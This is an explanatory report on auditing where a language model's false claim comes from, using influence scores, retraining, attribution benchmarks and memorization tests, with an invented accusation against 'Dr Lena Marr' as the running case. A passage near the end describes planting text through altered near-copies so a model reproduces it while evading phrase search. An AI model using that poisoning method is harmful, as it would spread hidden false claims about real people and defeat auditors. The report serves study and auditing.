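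All these methods can miss the source of a claim that many documents repeat. If ten websites carry the accusation against Marr, retraining without one of them leaves nine, and the model still outputs the accusation. Removing any single document doesn't stop the model from outputting an invented claim either, so these methods may fail to find an influential document in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in real data. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate in the corpus, counterfactual memorization fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. The models trained without an article were often still trained on its near-duplicates.

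Training on smaller subsets helps, because a small subset is more likely to miss most of the copies. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model makes the claim whenever at least one supporting document is in its training data. A document then makes a difference only when the subset contains none of the others. The table shows how much including one document raises the probability that the model makes the claim:

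| Training data for each model | If one document makes the claim | If ten documents make the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, with or without the document | 1 | 0 |
| Random half | 1 | 0.002 |
| Random quarter | 1 | 0.075 |
| Random tenth | 1 | 0.39 |

Ilyas and colleagues make the same argument about a photograph of a plane against a blue sky, and found that smaller subsets sometimes revealed groups of near-duplicates that larger ones missed. But in the last row of the table, a datamodel would pick out the right documents and overstate their joint effect. It would add up ten weights of 0.39 and predict that removing all ten documents lowers the probability by 3.9, when the largest possible drop is 1. If the model needed to see five of the ten documents before it learned the claim, the effect of one document would be about 0.25 with random halves and under 0.01 with random tenths, and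 nobody knows in advance how many documents a claim needs. A model trained on a tenth of the corpus is also worse overall, and may behave differently for that reason alone.

MAGIC has a related weakness. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one backward pass is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset, because the method adds up the scores of the documents in it. If the model has learned the claim so well that each of the ten copies scores close to zero, the sum of their scores is also close to zero, even though removing all ten would stop the model from making the accusation. The published accuracy figures would hardly reveal this, since a random 1 percent of the data almost never contains all ten copies.

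It is more reliable to remove the documents as a group and retrain. If the accusation disappears when all ten are gone, they caused it together. The result can depend on which documents are removed, though. Ilyas and colleagues used a datamodel to choose the group, removing the examples with the largest weights and retraining to check. For 90 percent of 300 test images, removing that group was enough to change the classification. When a claim is heavily repeated, the weights may be too small to guide the choice.

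An auditor could instead remove every document that a claim search finds. If the search misses an eleventh website, the retrained model may still make the accusation, which would then look invented. If the group is too broad, such as every story about a doctor accused of misconduct, removing it would probably suppress the accusation even if the model had invented it. A careful auditor would state the rule for choosing documents before retraining, remove a random group of the same size as a comparison, and repeat both runs several times.

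### Cost

| Method | Where researchers tested it | Preparing the corpus once | Tracing one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without a document or group | Any model | The original training run | At least one more full run, and several to average out chance |
| Datamodels (Ilyas and colleagues) | 50,000 images | 300,000 networks; about 7.5 days on eight graphics processors | Running every network on the output and fitting one function |
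| Counterfactual influence (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.1 million documents | 400 models | Running every model on the output |
| TRAK (Park and colleagues) | Image classifiers and small language models | About 5 to 100 models, and a gradient for every example in each | One gradient per model and a comparison with the stored ones |
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Image classifier; fine-tuning of language models | One run with saved states | Three to five times the computation of that run |

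Choe and colleagues estimate that one pass over a pretraining corpus often costs more than $1 million. At $1 million a pass, training 400 models on a quarter of the corpus each would cost $100 million, and training 300,000 models on half of it each would cost $150 billion. Either set of models could then be reused for every later output, whereas MAGIC would cost $3 million to $5 million for each output. A wealthy developer could therefore conceivably retrain once or twice for a serious accusation, but methods that need many runs are realistic mainly for small models or post-training data. A small stand-in model may never have learned the claim in question, so a negative result from one is weak evidence about the large model.

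Retraining without any of the documents that state the Marr claim should remove the accusation if the model copied or reworded it, but not if the model merged two doctors' records or invented it. Removing either doctor's record should end a merged claim, while an invented claim should survive the removal of any small group of documents. Single-document scores cannot separate an invented claim from one that many documents repeat. Telling a copy from a paraphrase requires reading the documents, because retraining gives the same result for both.

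## Controlled tests of attribution scores

Influence scores and TRAK scores predict what retraining would do, but hardly anyone can retrain a large model to check them. Researchers have instead built smaller tests where they know the right answer beforehand, because they wrote the training documents themselves or removed particular ones. The results help show how far an auditor can trust a high score.

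### Stating a fact and teaching it

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early test of this kind, FTRACE-TREX. Its training documents are about 448,000 sentences from Wikipedia summaries, each labeled with the facts it expresses. The researchers fine-tuned mT5, a Google language model, on these sentences and gave it fill-in-the-blank questions before and after. They focused mainly on facts the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model presumably learned those facts from the sentences that express them, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highest.

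The main measure is the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). A question scores 1 if the highest-ranked true source comes first in the list, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.25 if it comes fourth, and the MRR is the average over all questions.

Park and colleagues ran three methods on this benchmark with a small version of mT5. One of them, TracIn, adds up gradient similarities from several points in training. For 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, they removed the sentences that a method had picked, fine-tuned the model again and measured the fall in accuracy, averaged over eight models. They did the same with the sentences labeled as sources in the benchmark.

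| Method | MRR | Fall in accuracy after removing its chosen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.77 | 10% |
| TRAK | 0.42 | 34% |
| TracIn | 0.09 | Not tested |
| The benchmark's own labels | 1 by definition | 12% |

BM25, which does not use the model, was by far the best at finding sentences that state the fact, but removing its choices from the training data hardly affected the answers. Removing every labelled source lowered accuracy by only 12 percent, while removing TRAK's choices lowered it by about three times as much.

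Park and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap. The labels may contain errors, though probably too few to account for its size. A model may also combine facts, so that "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" together answer a question about the pyramid's country, although neither sentence is labeled as stating the answer. It may also learn from parallel cases, calling a person from Korea a "Korean" because it has read that a person from Bulgaria is a Bulgarian. Finally, mT5 may have partly known many of the facts already, since its pretraining text included Wikipedia.

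Park and colleagues conclude that searching for documents that support an output ("fact tracing") is a different task from searching for documents that caused it ("behavior tracing"). For the Marr claim, BM25 might find the blog post that Marr's lawyers want taken down, but the documents to remove before the next training run could be different ones. However, the evidence for a gap this wide comes from 50 questions and one small fine-tuned model.

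Ranking scores depend heavily on the set-up. After much tuning, Akyürek and colleagues got an MRR of 0.49 for TracIn with the fine-tuned model, and 0.62 with gradients from the model before fine-tuning. The earlier model had not yet learned the facts, so part of what TracIn picks up is probably similarity of wording. They also made the task easier by ranking only the true sources and up to 300 other sentences for each question: BM25's top 100 results, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 random sentences of any kind. Chang and colleagues got an MRR of 0.401 for TRAK in a similarly small setting, but only 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million sentences in their own collection.

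BM25 still outperforms gradient methods on this benchmark when the test uses newer models. *DATE-LM* (2025) repeats the test with 285 facts and 6,708 training examples, and measures the share of true sources that appear in the first 50 results. For Pythia with 1 billion parameters, BM25 found 78 percent of the sources and the best gradient method found 23 percent. For a Llama model of the same size, BM25 found 86 percent and gradient similarity found 13 percent.

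Akyürek and colleagues suspected that their benchmark favoured BM25 because questions and sources share so many words. They made a second version with paraphrased relations and invented entities, each written in four ways (such as "4-entity" and "IV-entity"). On this version, TracIn reached an MRR of 1.00 and BM25 reached 0.88. True sources made up 99.5 percent of TracIn's first ten results and 52 percent of BM25's. Gradient methods can evidently find sources when the model did not already know a fact and the wording varies, at least among a few hundred candidates.

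The documents that state a fact and the documents that teach it to the model also seem to overlap more as models grow. Retraining their 8-billion-parameter model was infeasible, so Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved document and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The documents that TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often for larger models and for models with more training. Many of the other top-ranked documents supported the answer indirectly, by reinforcing what the model tends to predict about a type of relation, a common entity or a name.

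### Invented facts, one change at a time

These benchmarks differ in their corpora, questions and models, so when two disagree it is hard to say why. In October 2026 Yu and colleagues published the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which varies one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on facts that exist nowhere else.

In one of its two tasks, each fact is about an invented function that returns the same invented value for every number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents, each about 140 words long, in seven genres that include tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated software tests. The questions have the form "The output of f2(67) is", and no training document about the function uses that phrasing. The other task teaches rules for sorting everyday objects into two queues by a single property.

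The researchers varied the number of documents teaching each fact from 1 to 50. In some versions of the function task, they also added *distractors*, single lines that have the same form as the question and end in the same value but are about a different function. In the Marr case, a distractor would be a sentence that makes the same accusation, in the same words, against another doctor.

The tests measured recall at N, the share of the N documents teaching a fact that were among the N highest-ranked. With 50 facts and no distractors, a random ranking would score 0.02 for any N. In the function task, as the number of documents teaching each fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. With distractors, TRAK's recall was close to zero at every N, and EK-FAC's also fell.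 No gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. The number of different facts in the corpus mattered much less.

BM25 did well throughout, but this benchmark favors it. Each invented function has a unique name that appears in the question and in every document about the function, so a keyword search will almost always find those documents.

### Why the signal fades

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods turn token scores into document scores. A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients. Suppose a fact appears in two tokens of a 200-token document, and those two score 10 each while the rest score 0. The document's average is 0.1, so it would rank below an unrelated document whose tokens all score 0.15. Averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document reverses the order, because the first document then scores 2 and the unrelated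 one still scores 0.15.

The loss makes matters worse, because the tokens that state the fact may have low scores themselves. The standard training loss, or *cross-entropy*, is −ln *p* for a token with probability *p*. Suppose a small change to the parameters raises *p* by an amount δ. Cross-entropy then falls by δ/*p*. Yu and colleagues compare it with the *negative log-odds* loss:

−ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = −ln *p* + ln (1 − *p*)

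The same change lowers this loss by δ/*p* + δ/(1 − *p*), which equals δ / [*p*(1 − *p*)]. The cross-entropy gradient is therefore the log-odds gradient multiplied by (1 − *p*). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size depending on the model's confidence.

At *p* = 0.99 the factor 1 − *p* is 0.01. Raising *p* by 0.001 lowers cross-entropy by about 0.001 and the log-odds loss by about 0.1. At *p* = 0.5 the factor is 0.5, so the cross-entropy gradient retains fifty times as much of the log-odds gradient for a token the model is unsure of as for one it predicts with 99 percent confidence. A model that has learned an invented value well from 50 documents will predict it confidently in all of them, which probably explains part of the fall in recall as N rises.

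Cross-entropy gradients are small for a token the model already predicts with near certainty, and this is accurate, because the model would learn almost nothing from seeing the token again. But an auditor wants to know which document the model learned the token from, and that learning happened earlier, when *p* was still low.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies separately and together. They computed the training documents' gradients with the log-odds loss, and they averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. These are the recall figures for gradient similarity on 50 functions, with 50 documents each and distractors:

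| Loss | All tokens | Ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all versions of the benchmark, the combination raised recall by between 35 points (TrackStar) and 72 points (gradient similarity). For one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy gave the highest token scores to the names of the objects and ranked the document 1,499th of 1,500. The log-odds loss gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome and ranked the document 12th.

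Changing the loss also helped on FTRACE-TREX, where the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained. With the log-odds loss, the fall in accuracy grew from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK. With both remedies, it grew from 7 to 23 percent for gradient similarity and from 30 to 46 percent for EK-FAC. Choosing the top tokens mattered much less, changing the result by at most six points in either direction. Park and colleagues had reported a 34 percent fall for the original TRAK, compared with 8 percent in this rerun, so implementation details evidently matter a great deal.

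Yu and colleagues name several limits. Their questions all have one-token answers, whereas the Marr claim is a dozen words long. They fine-tuned each model on a single task and did not test pretraining on mixed text. Someone has to choose how many top tokens to keep, and in a real case there would be no known sources to tune that number on. They also call for benchmarks in which shared words are a less reliable shortcut. As in the FakeWiki benchmark, every answer has a true source, so the results do not cover claims that have none.

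### Facts that survive without their sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues took the opposite approach in November 2026, by removing facts. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested the models on facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer above all the prepared alternatives (32 on average) under three different phrasings. They focused on facts whose two entities occur together at least ten times in the corpus, of which there were 601 in the openly licensed text and 3,221 in Wikipedia.

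For every learned fact, they deleted each sentence that mentions both of its entities. They also deleted sentences that mention only one of them, unless that entity was very common in the corpus. Then they trained new models on the remaining text.

| | Open text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on supported facts, full corpus | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts that only the full model had learned | 52 | 261 |
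| Highest share of top ten sentences naming both entities | 35% | 26% |

The falls of 3.7 and 3.2 points are the net result of larger losses and gains. The full model's accuracy of 18.8 percent on 601 facts is about 113 facts. If 52 of them were lost, the filtered model must have gained about 30 that the full model got wrong. Some gains occurred because filtering removed a competing answer. With the sentences about Warsaw gone, for example, "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains may be chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and shuffled the data differently each time. On these figures, the filtered model still got right more than half of the facts the full model had learned, without the sentences that joined their two entities.

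Part of the reason may be that the filter was incomplete. It checks each sentence separately for known names and their variants. If an article names a singer in one sentence and continues "She was born in France" in the next, the filter would keep the second sentence, because France is too common to filter out. The model may also have guessed well. Chang and colleagues found indirect documents that reinforce expectations about names and relations, and these could lead a model to connect a French-sounding name with France without any sentence about that person.

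A model that guesses a singer was born in France because the singer has a French name will be wrong if the singer was born in Belgium. Such guesses can produce false claims that no document states, but they also produce many correct answers, so the lack of a source does not by itself show that a claim is false.

The result also complicates the test of retraining without every document that states a claim. A model that copied the blog post might still make a similar accusation against Marr after retraining without it, if most stories about suspended doctors involve falsified data. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that the original model had invented the accusation. Specific details are better evidence, because the retrained model might guess that the reason was falsified data but is unlikely to guess the year 2019. An auditor should therefore record which parts of the claim survive.

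Sindlinger and colleagues then tested whether influence scores identify the deleted sentences. They scored the deleted sentences and a sample of 5 million others, and ranked each by its influence on the right answer minus its influence on a wrong one. They looked only at facts that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not, where the deleted sentences had made a difference. Even for these facts, at most 35 percent (open text) and 26 percent (Wikipedia) of the ten top-ranked sentences named both entities.

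For the Wikipedia model, with K-FAC (EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction), 66 percent of the top ten texts named only one of the two entities and 19 percent named both. About a fifth had no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to the step that scales every gradient to length 1, which gives a lot of weight to a single mention in a very short text. Another 4 to 9 percent stated the same relation with a different answer, such as the capital of Germany for a question about France.

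The lists for these facts consisted mostly of sentences naming one entity, even though the training data contained sentences stating the facts. An auditor could easily misread such a list. If the top documents for the Marr claim were Marr's staff page and a few stories about other suspended doctors, the claim would look like a recombination, but the training data could still contain a sentence stating it.

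The scores worked better on grammar. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences with a given construction from the training data, the larger models' accuracy fell to chance or below for three of the four constructions studied. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences shared the construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 percent did, although a word search found such sentences every time.

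Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, showed that models learn grammar partly from sentences that don't contain the phenomenon being tested. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence, set aside those containing the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest and retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, and the pattern held in all five models they trained. Sentences containing the phenomenon made up at most 34.1 percent of the 60,000 most influential overall. At least for grammar, then, a highly ranked document that lacks the phenomenon may still have influenced the model. The result may not extend to larger models or to facts about one person, because the models had only 67 million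 parameters and a rule of grammar has far more indirect support than such a fact.

### Does concentrated influence mean reproduction?

If single documents are hard to interpret, the distribution of scores across the whole ranking may be more informative. A copied sentence should depend on one or a few documents, while an invented one should depend on many that each contribute a little.

The largest comparison of this kind is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that need simple mathematical steps.

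To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each document's influence on an answer by the model's total loss on that answer, measured in nats. For example, an influence of 0.5 on an answer with a loss of 5 nats gives a score of 0.1 per nat.

Documents usually had more influence per nat on factual answers than on mathematical ones. Their influence also varied more across factual questions than across mathematical ones, as one would expect if each fact depended on particular documents that the sample might not include. The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of factual questions in the smaller model and 30 percent in the larger, compared with 7.4 percent and zero for mathematical questions. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method, such as code that calculates the slope of a line.

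The top documents for a recalled fact can have more influence than those for a calculation, even if influence is less concentrated for the fact. For example, if the top documents for a fact hold 10 units of influence out of 100, and those for a calculation hold 3 out of 20, the fact's top documents have more influence but a smaller share of the total (10 percent against 15). In the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents held a larger share for mathematical questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times before it remembers it, which would spread the influence out. They also warn that noise could be responsible. For the mathematical question with the steepest ranking, the top document was an unrelated table about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

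Concentration would be hard to interpret even if the scores were perfect. The following table uses invented scores for four versions of the Marr claim, each with a total positive influence of 100:

| How the claim arose | Documents with influence | Share of the top document | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from one blog post | The post (50) and 500 others (0.1 each) | 50% | 51% |
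| Merged from two records | Two records (25 each) and 500 others (0.1 each) | 25% | 51% |
| Copied from 500 websites | 500 pages (0.2 each) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Invented | 1,000 stories (0.1 each) | 0.1% | 1% |

The top-ten share separates claims with few sources from claims with many, not reproduced claims from fabricated ones. By this measure, a claim merged from a few sources looks like a copied one, and a widely repeated falsehood looks like an invention.

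Sampling is a further problem. The 5 million documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens, and a sample of that size from the smaller Olmo 3 model's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of including any given blog post. Without the post, the influence on a claim copied from it would look spread out. A reliable measurement would require running influence functions on the full corpus, which means fitting the curvature once per model and then using about 153,000 GPU-hours for scoring, which many outputs can share.

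In a result that may be more useful, the same study by Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. The average correlation between two factual questions was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger. Between two questions about slopes, it was 0.32 in the smaller model, which means many documents that helped with one calculation also helped with another.

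An auditor could adapt this comparison by scoring the same accusation against several other doctors. If the model invented the claim from a general pattern, the same stories should rank high for all of them, while a blog post about Marr should rank high only for Marr. The auditor would need to control the wording carefully, because format alone can produce a correlation. Two factual questions, about the symbol for gold and the larva of a housefly, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and ended in quotation marks. The auditor would also have to use the audited model's own scores, because the two Cohere models' scores for identical questions had an average correlation of only 0.02.

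### Attribution on false answers

Ruis and colleagues chose their factual questions so that each model answered half of them wrongly, which allows a rough check of how concentrated influence is for false claims. They found that the influence of the top 500 documents follows a power law, meaning that a document's influence is proportional to its rank raised to a negative exponent. A more negative exponent means that influence is more concentrated. In the smaller model, the average exponent was −0.34 for both right and wrong answers. In the larger model, it was −0.32 for right answers and −0.34 for wrong ones, a difference well within the spread between questions. With an exponent of −0.34, the 100th document has about 21 percent of the top document's influence, and with −0.32 about 23 percent.

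By this measure, concentration does not distinguish true answers from false ones. The comparison does not test whether it distinguishes reproduced falsehoods from fabricated claims, because it puts all wrong answers in one group. For instance, the larger model answered that the smallest member of the camel family is the dromedary, when it is the vicuña. The model might have learned that mistake from a page that contained it, or produced it because "dromedary" is the more familiar word. The comparison also included only about 20 wrong answers per model, and the researchers scored them against only a sample of the pretraining text.

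Attribution has had more success with false outputs whose source the researchers planted. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, inserted errors into a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. For example, when an article and its summary both mentioned England, half of the time they changed "England" to "China" in the summary. They did the same with three other pairs of places, and the altered examples for each pair made up between 0.35 and 1.17 percent of the training data. A model that they fine-tuned on this data made the same substitutions in its summaries. They then tried to trace the model's errors back to the altered examples.

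TracIn and an embedding method both did worse than BM25. The researchers argue against looking only for training examples that made a wrong output more likely, because many examples make both the wrong output and its corrected version more likely. Their method compares the two effects. It makes two copies of the finished model, then trains one for a few steps on the corrected outputs and the other for a few steps on the wrong ones. Each training example's score is its loss under the corrected copy minus its loss under the other. An altered summary that says "China" has a high loss under the corrected copy and a low loss under the other, so it scores high.

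The method reached a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 means that every altered example ranks above every unaltered one. It also helped reduce errors that nobody had planted. Removing the examples it picked and retraining cut the number of invented names in summaries of *New York Times* articles by 70 percent, compared with 20 percent for the best competing method.

An auditor could use the same contrast, comparing "Dr Lena Marr's hospital suspended her in 2019" with "Dr Lena Marr's hospital promoted her in 2019" to cancel the influence of documents that merely mention Marr or the hospital. This requires a corrected sentence, so someone must already know that the accusation is false. Ladhak and colleagues also worked with errors that came from faulty training examples, and planted many hundreds of examples of each substitution. Their results do not show what the scores look like when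 the training data contains no faulty example. Neither they nor Ruis and colleagues sorted false claims by whether a document states them, so using concentration to detect fabrication remains untested.

Influence concentrated in a few documents would suggest that the model copied, reworded or merged training text to produce the Marr claim, and someone would have to read the top documents to tell which. Widely spread influence would fit a claim the model invented, but also one it copied that hundreds of websites repeat. A search for documents that state the claim would separate those two cases more reliably than the scores could.

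## Testing the model itself for memorized text

Text search, influence functions and retraining all need the training data, which most leading developers keep secret. A memorization test needs only the model and a text that someone suspects it has stored. For the Marr claim, that text could be the accusation itself or the blog post that may lie behind it. The main tests take different inputs and have different rules for a positive result:

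| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The first half of a passage | The model's continuation | The continuation matches the second half |
| Emission probability | Both halves | The probability that the model continues the first half with exactly the second | A higher probability than comparable unseen text gets |
| Reference comparison | The whole passage | The model's loss and a reference model's loss | The model's loss is clearly lower |
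| Membership inference | The whole passage | A score, often built from the loss | A score that few unseen texts reach |
| Activation probe | A passage or question | A classifier's score, calculated from the model's internal activations | A score above a cutoff fitted on labelled examples |

### Completing a passage

Testers usually run completion tests with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives the same continuation every time. For the blog post, a tester could enter "Dr Lena Marr's hospital suspended her" and check whether the model continues with "in 2019 for falsifying trial data".

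If the prompt gives away the passage, a match is not evidence that the model memorized it. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages that they had put in the prompt, and it repeated 3,000 passages from its training data no more often than 3,000 others. They found the same weakness in a more serious method, which searches for a prompt that is shorter than the passage and makes the model output it. The method made Llama 2 13B output a famous hockey quotation, but also a remark that a basketball player made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

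The prompt also affects how much training text a model reproduces. Barmina and colleagues prompted their models with everyday sentences and with the first 50 tokens of real training documents. Between 9.0 and 13.6 percent of the continuations of training documents contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data, compared with fewer than 1 percent after everyday sentences. But only 1.0 to 2.2 percent reproduced the true continuation of the document in the prompt. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a tester who checked only for the true continuation would have missed them.

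To compare ordinary use with deliberate extraction, the researchers divide the reproduction rate under ordinary prompts by the sum of that rate and the rate under training-text prompts. A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For everyday sentences and sentences resembling the training data, the scores for long matches ran from 0.035 to 0.220. With no prompt, Olmo 3 32B scored 0.82, because it reproduced long passages more often that way than when prompted with training text. Sampling more than once also matters. When they drew ten continuations of each everyday sentence, 3.3 to 7.2 percent of the sentences had at least one continuation containing a long match.

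### Completion after the passage is gone

A successful completion would be strong evidence of copying if models could complete only passages they had read. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting the completed passages and training again:

1. They trained models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
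2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and recorded the passages for which it produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages.
3. They slid a 50-token window over the corpus and deleted the window wherever it shared a run of *n* tokens with a completed passage. With *n* set to 50, this removes only exact copies. With *n* set to 5, it removes any window that has five consecutive tokens in common with a completed passage.
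4. They trained a new model on what remained and repeated the test on the deleted passages.

The new models still completed up to about 40 percent of the deleted passages after exact filtering, and about 1 percent after the strictest filtering. For the model with 1.6 billion parameters, that was roughly 60,000 and 1,500 passages. The proportions changed little with model size.

One cause was near-duplicates. The researchers picked some of the surviving passages at random, searched the corpus for texts within a few edits of each, and found near-duplicates for every one. The exact filter leaves in a copy with one comma changed within the 50 tokens, so the model can still learn the passage from it. A second cause was short overlaps. A filter set to 20 tokens leaves every shared run of 19 or fewer, and the model can join these pieces.

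The third cause was predictability. Some passages continue a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals, and a model that has learned the pattern can complete them without having memorized them. As the filter became stricter, predictable passages made up more of the survivors, while famous quotations became rarer. To check this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different data, complete the same survivors. It could complete a larger share of them as the filter became stricter. They found no survivor that required anything more creative than reconstructing nearby text or continuing a recognizable pattern.

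Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment as one of ten in a single training run. Their version of OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completed 74.4 percent of the test passages, far more than the original 40 percent, although none had appeared word for word in its training data. One possible reason is that their run used about six times as many tokens, which leaves room for more near-duplicates, but the models and corpora also differed. The replication confirms that the effect exists, but its size remains uncertain.

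People can also produce the effect on purpose. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. They replaced some tokens with random ones or switched letters between upper and lower case, so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. They then fine-tuned existing models on the copies. When they replaced about half of the tokens in one text, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. Cutting a text into chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed. Someone who wanted a model to accuse Marr could use the same method to plant the accusation in a form that a phrase search would not find.

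Researchers disagree about what follows for completion tests. Cooper and colleagues argue in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that a model can only output a long training passage if its parameters encode that passage. They add that Liu and colleagues treated passages as absent from the training data although near-copies remained there, and that a valid test would count those passages as present. The dispute is largely about the word "absent", since Liu and colleagues themselves describe many of the surviving passages as members of the training data under another definition. For an audit, a completion that comes from a near-duplicate is still a reproduction, but it doesn't identify which document was in the training data. If the corpus contained the reworded article about Marr but not the blog post, a model might conceivably still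 complete the blog post's sentence.

### How probable the passage is

A completion test gives only a yes or a no. The probability that the model emits the second half of the passage is more informative. It is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token. If there are seven tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.48. If one of them is a year and the model gives it only 0.1, the product falls to 0.05. Greedy decoding would then probably output a different year, and the completion test would report a failure even though the model gave the other six tokens high probability.

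The tester then has to decide how high a probability must be. Cooper and colleagues set the cutoff with *controls*, which are passages of the same type, length and format that the model cannot have read because someone wrote them after its training ended. They score the suspected passage and *N* controls in the same way and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

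If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the blog post, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent. A tester who accepts false positives for 1 percent of unseen passages would call the post memorized. With only 20 controls, *p* can't fall below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, so that tester could never call a passage memorized.

This method also handles prompts that give the answer away, because if the model repeats whatever the prompt contains, the controls score as high as the suspected passage and the test does not count the passage as memorized. Its weak point is the choice of controls. A control that quotes older text raises the score cutoff, and some texts have no good control. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new ones. For the blog post, suitable controls would be posts from after the training cutoff that accuse other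 little-known doctors.

Longer passages give much better evidence of memorization. For 10-token continuations of Wikipedia text, the controls set the cutoff at a probability of 0.95. For 50-token continuations the cutoff was 0.0000089, because unseen text of that length almost never gets a noticeable probability. After subtracting the false positive rate, which was held at about 0.1 percent, the test found memorization in 2.64 percent of the training passages with 50-token continuations and 1.06 percent of those with 10-token continuations. The end of the Marr sentence is about as long as the 10-token continuations.

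Cooper and colleagues also ran the comparison on four whole books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, pairing each with a newer book by the same author. They removed quotations from older works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a later *Hunger Games* novel, then used the score of the newer book's highest-scoring 50-token passage as the cutoff. The cutoffs ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Passages above the cutoff covered 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage in the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, was above the cutoff.

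A passage can be above the cutoff and still be too improbable for the model to produce in practice. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to extract only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text *extractably memorized* only if it passes the comparison with the controls and a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

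### Probabilistic copies

The difference between what a model encodes and what it will output has become a legal issue. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) ask whether a model contains a copy of a book that it might or might not generate. They describe memorization as a probability distribution so sharply peaked that one sequence dominates.

Their examples show that extraction works much better for some books than for others. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, matching the original at 99.2 percent. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model wrote a different story, but it named the book's main character, James Stark, even though the prompt did not include his name. It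 had therefore learned this fact from the book or from other pages about it, without reproducing the text. A model could likewise learn an accusation against a doctor from the blog post without being able to reproduce the post, so a failed completion would not rule out the post as the source.

Courts have reached opposite conclusions on whether a model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs. The same year, an English court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. No American court has yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper think that, under current law, American courts will probably find a copy only if the work is easy to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. On that approach,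 the 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* that a user could realistically extract would presumably matter more than the 68.5 percent that beats the controls.

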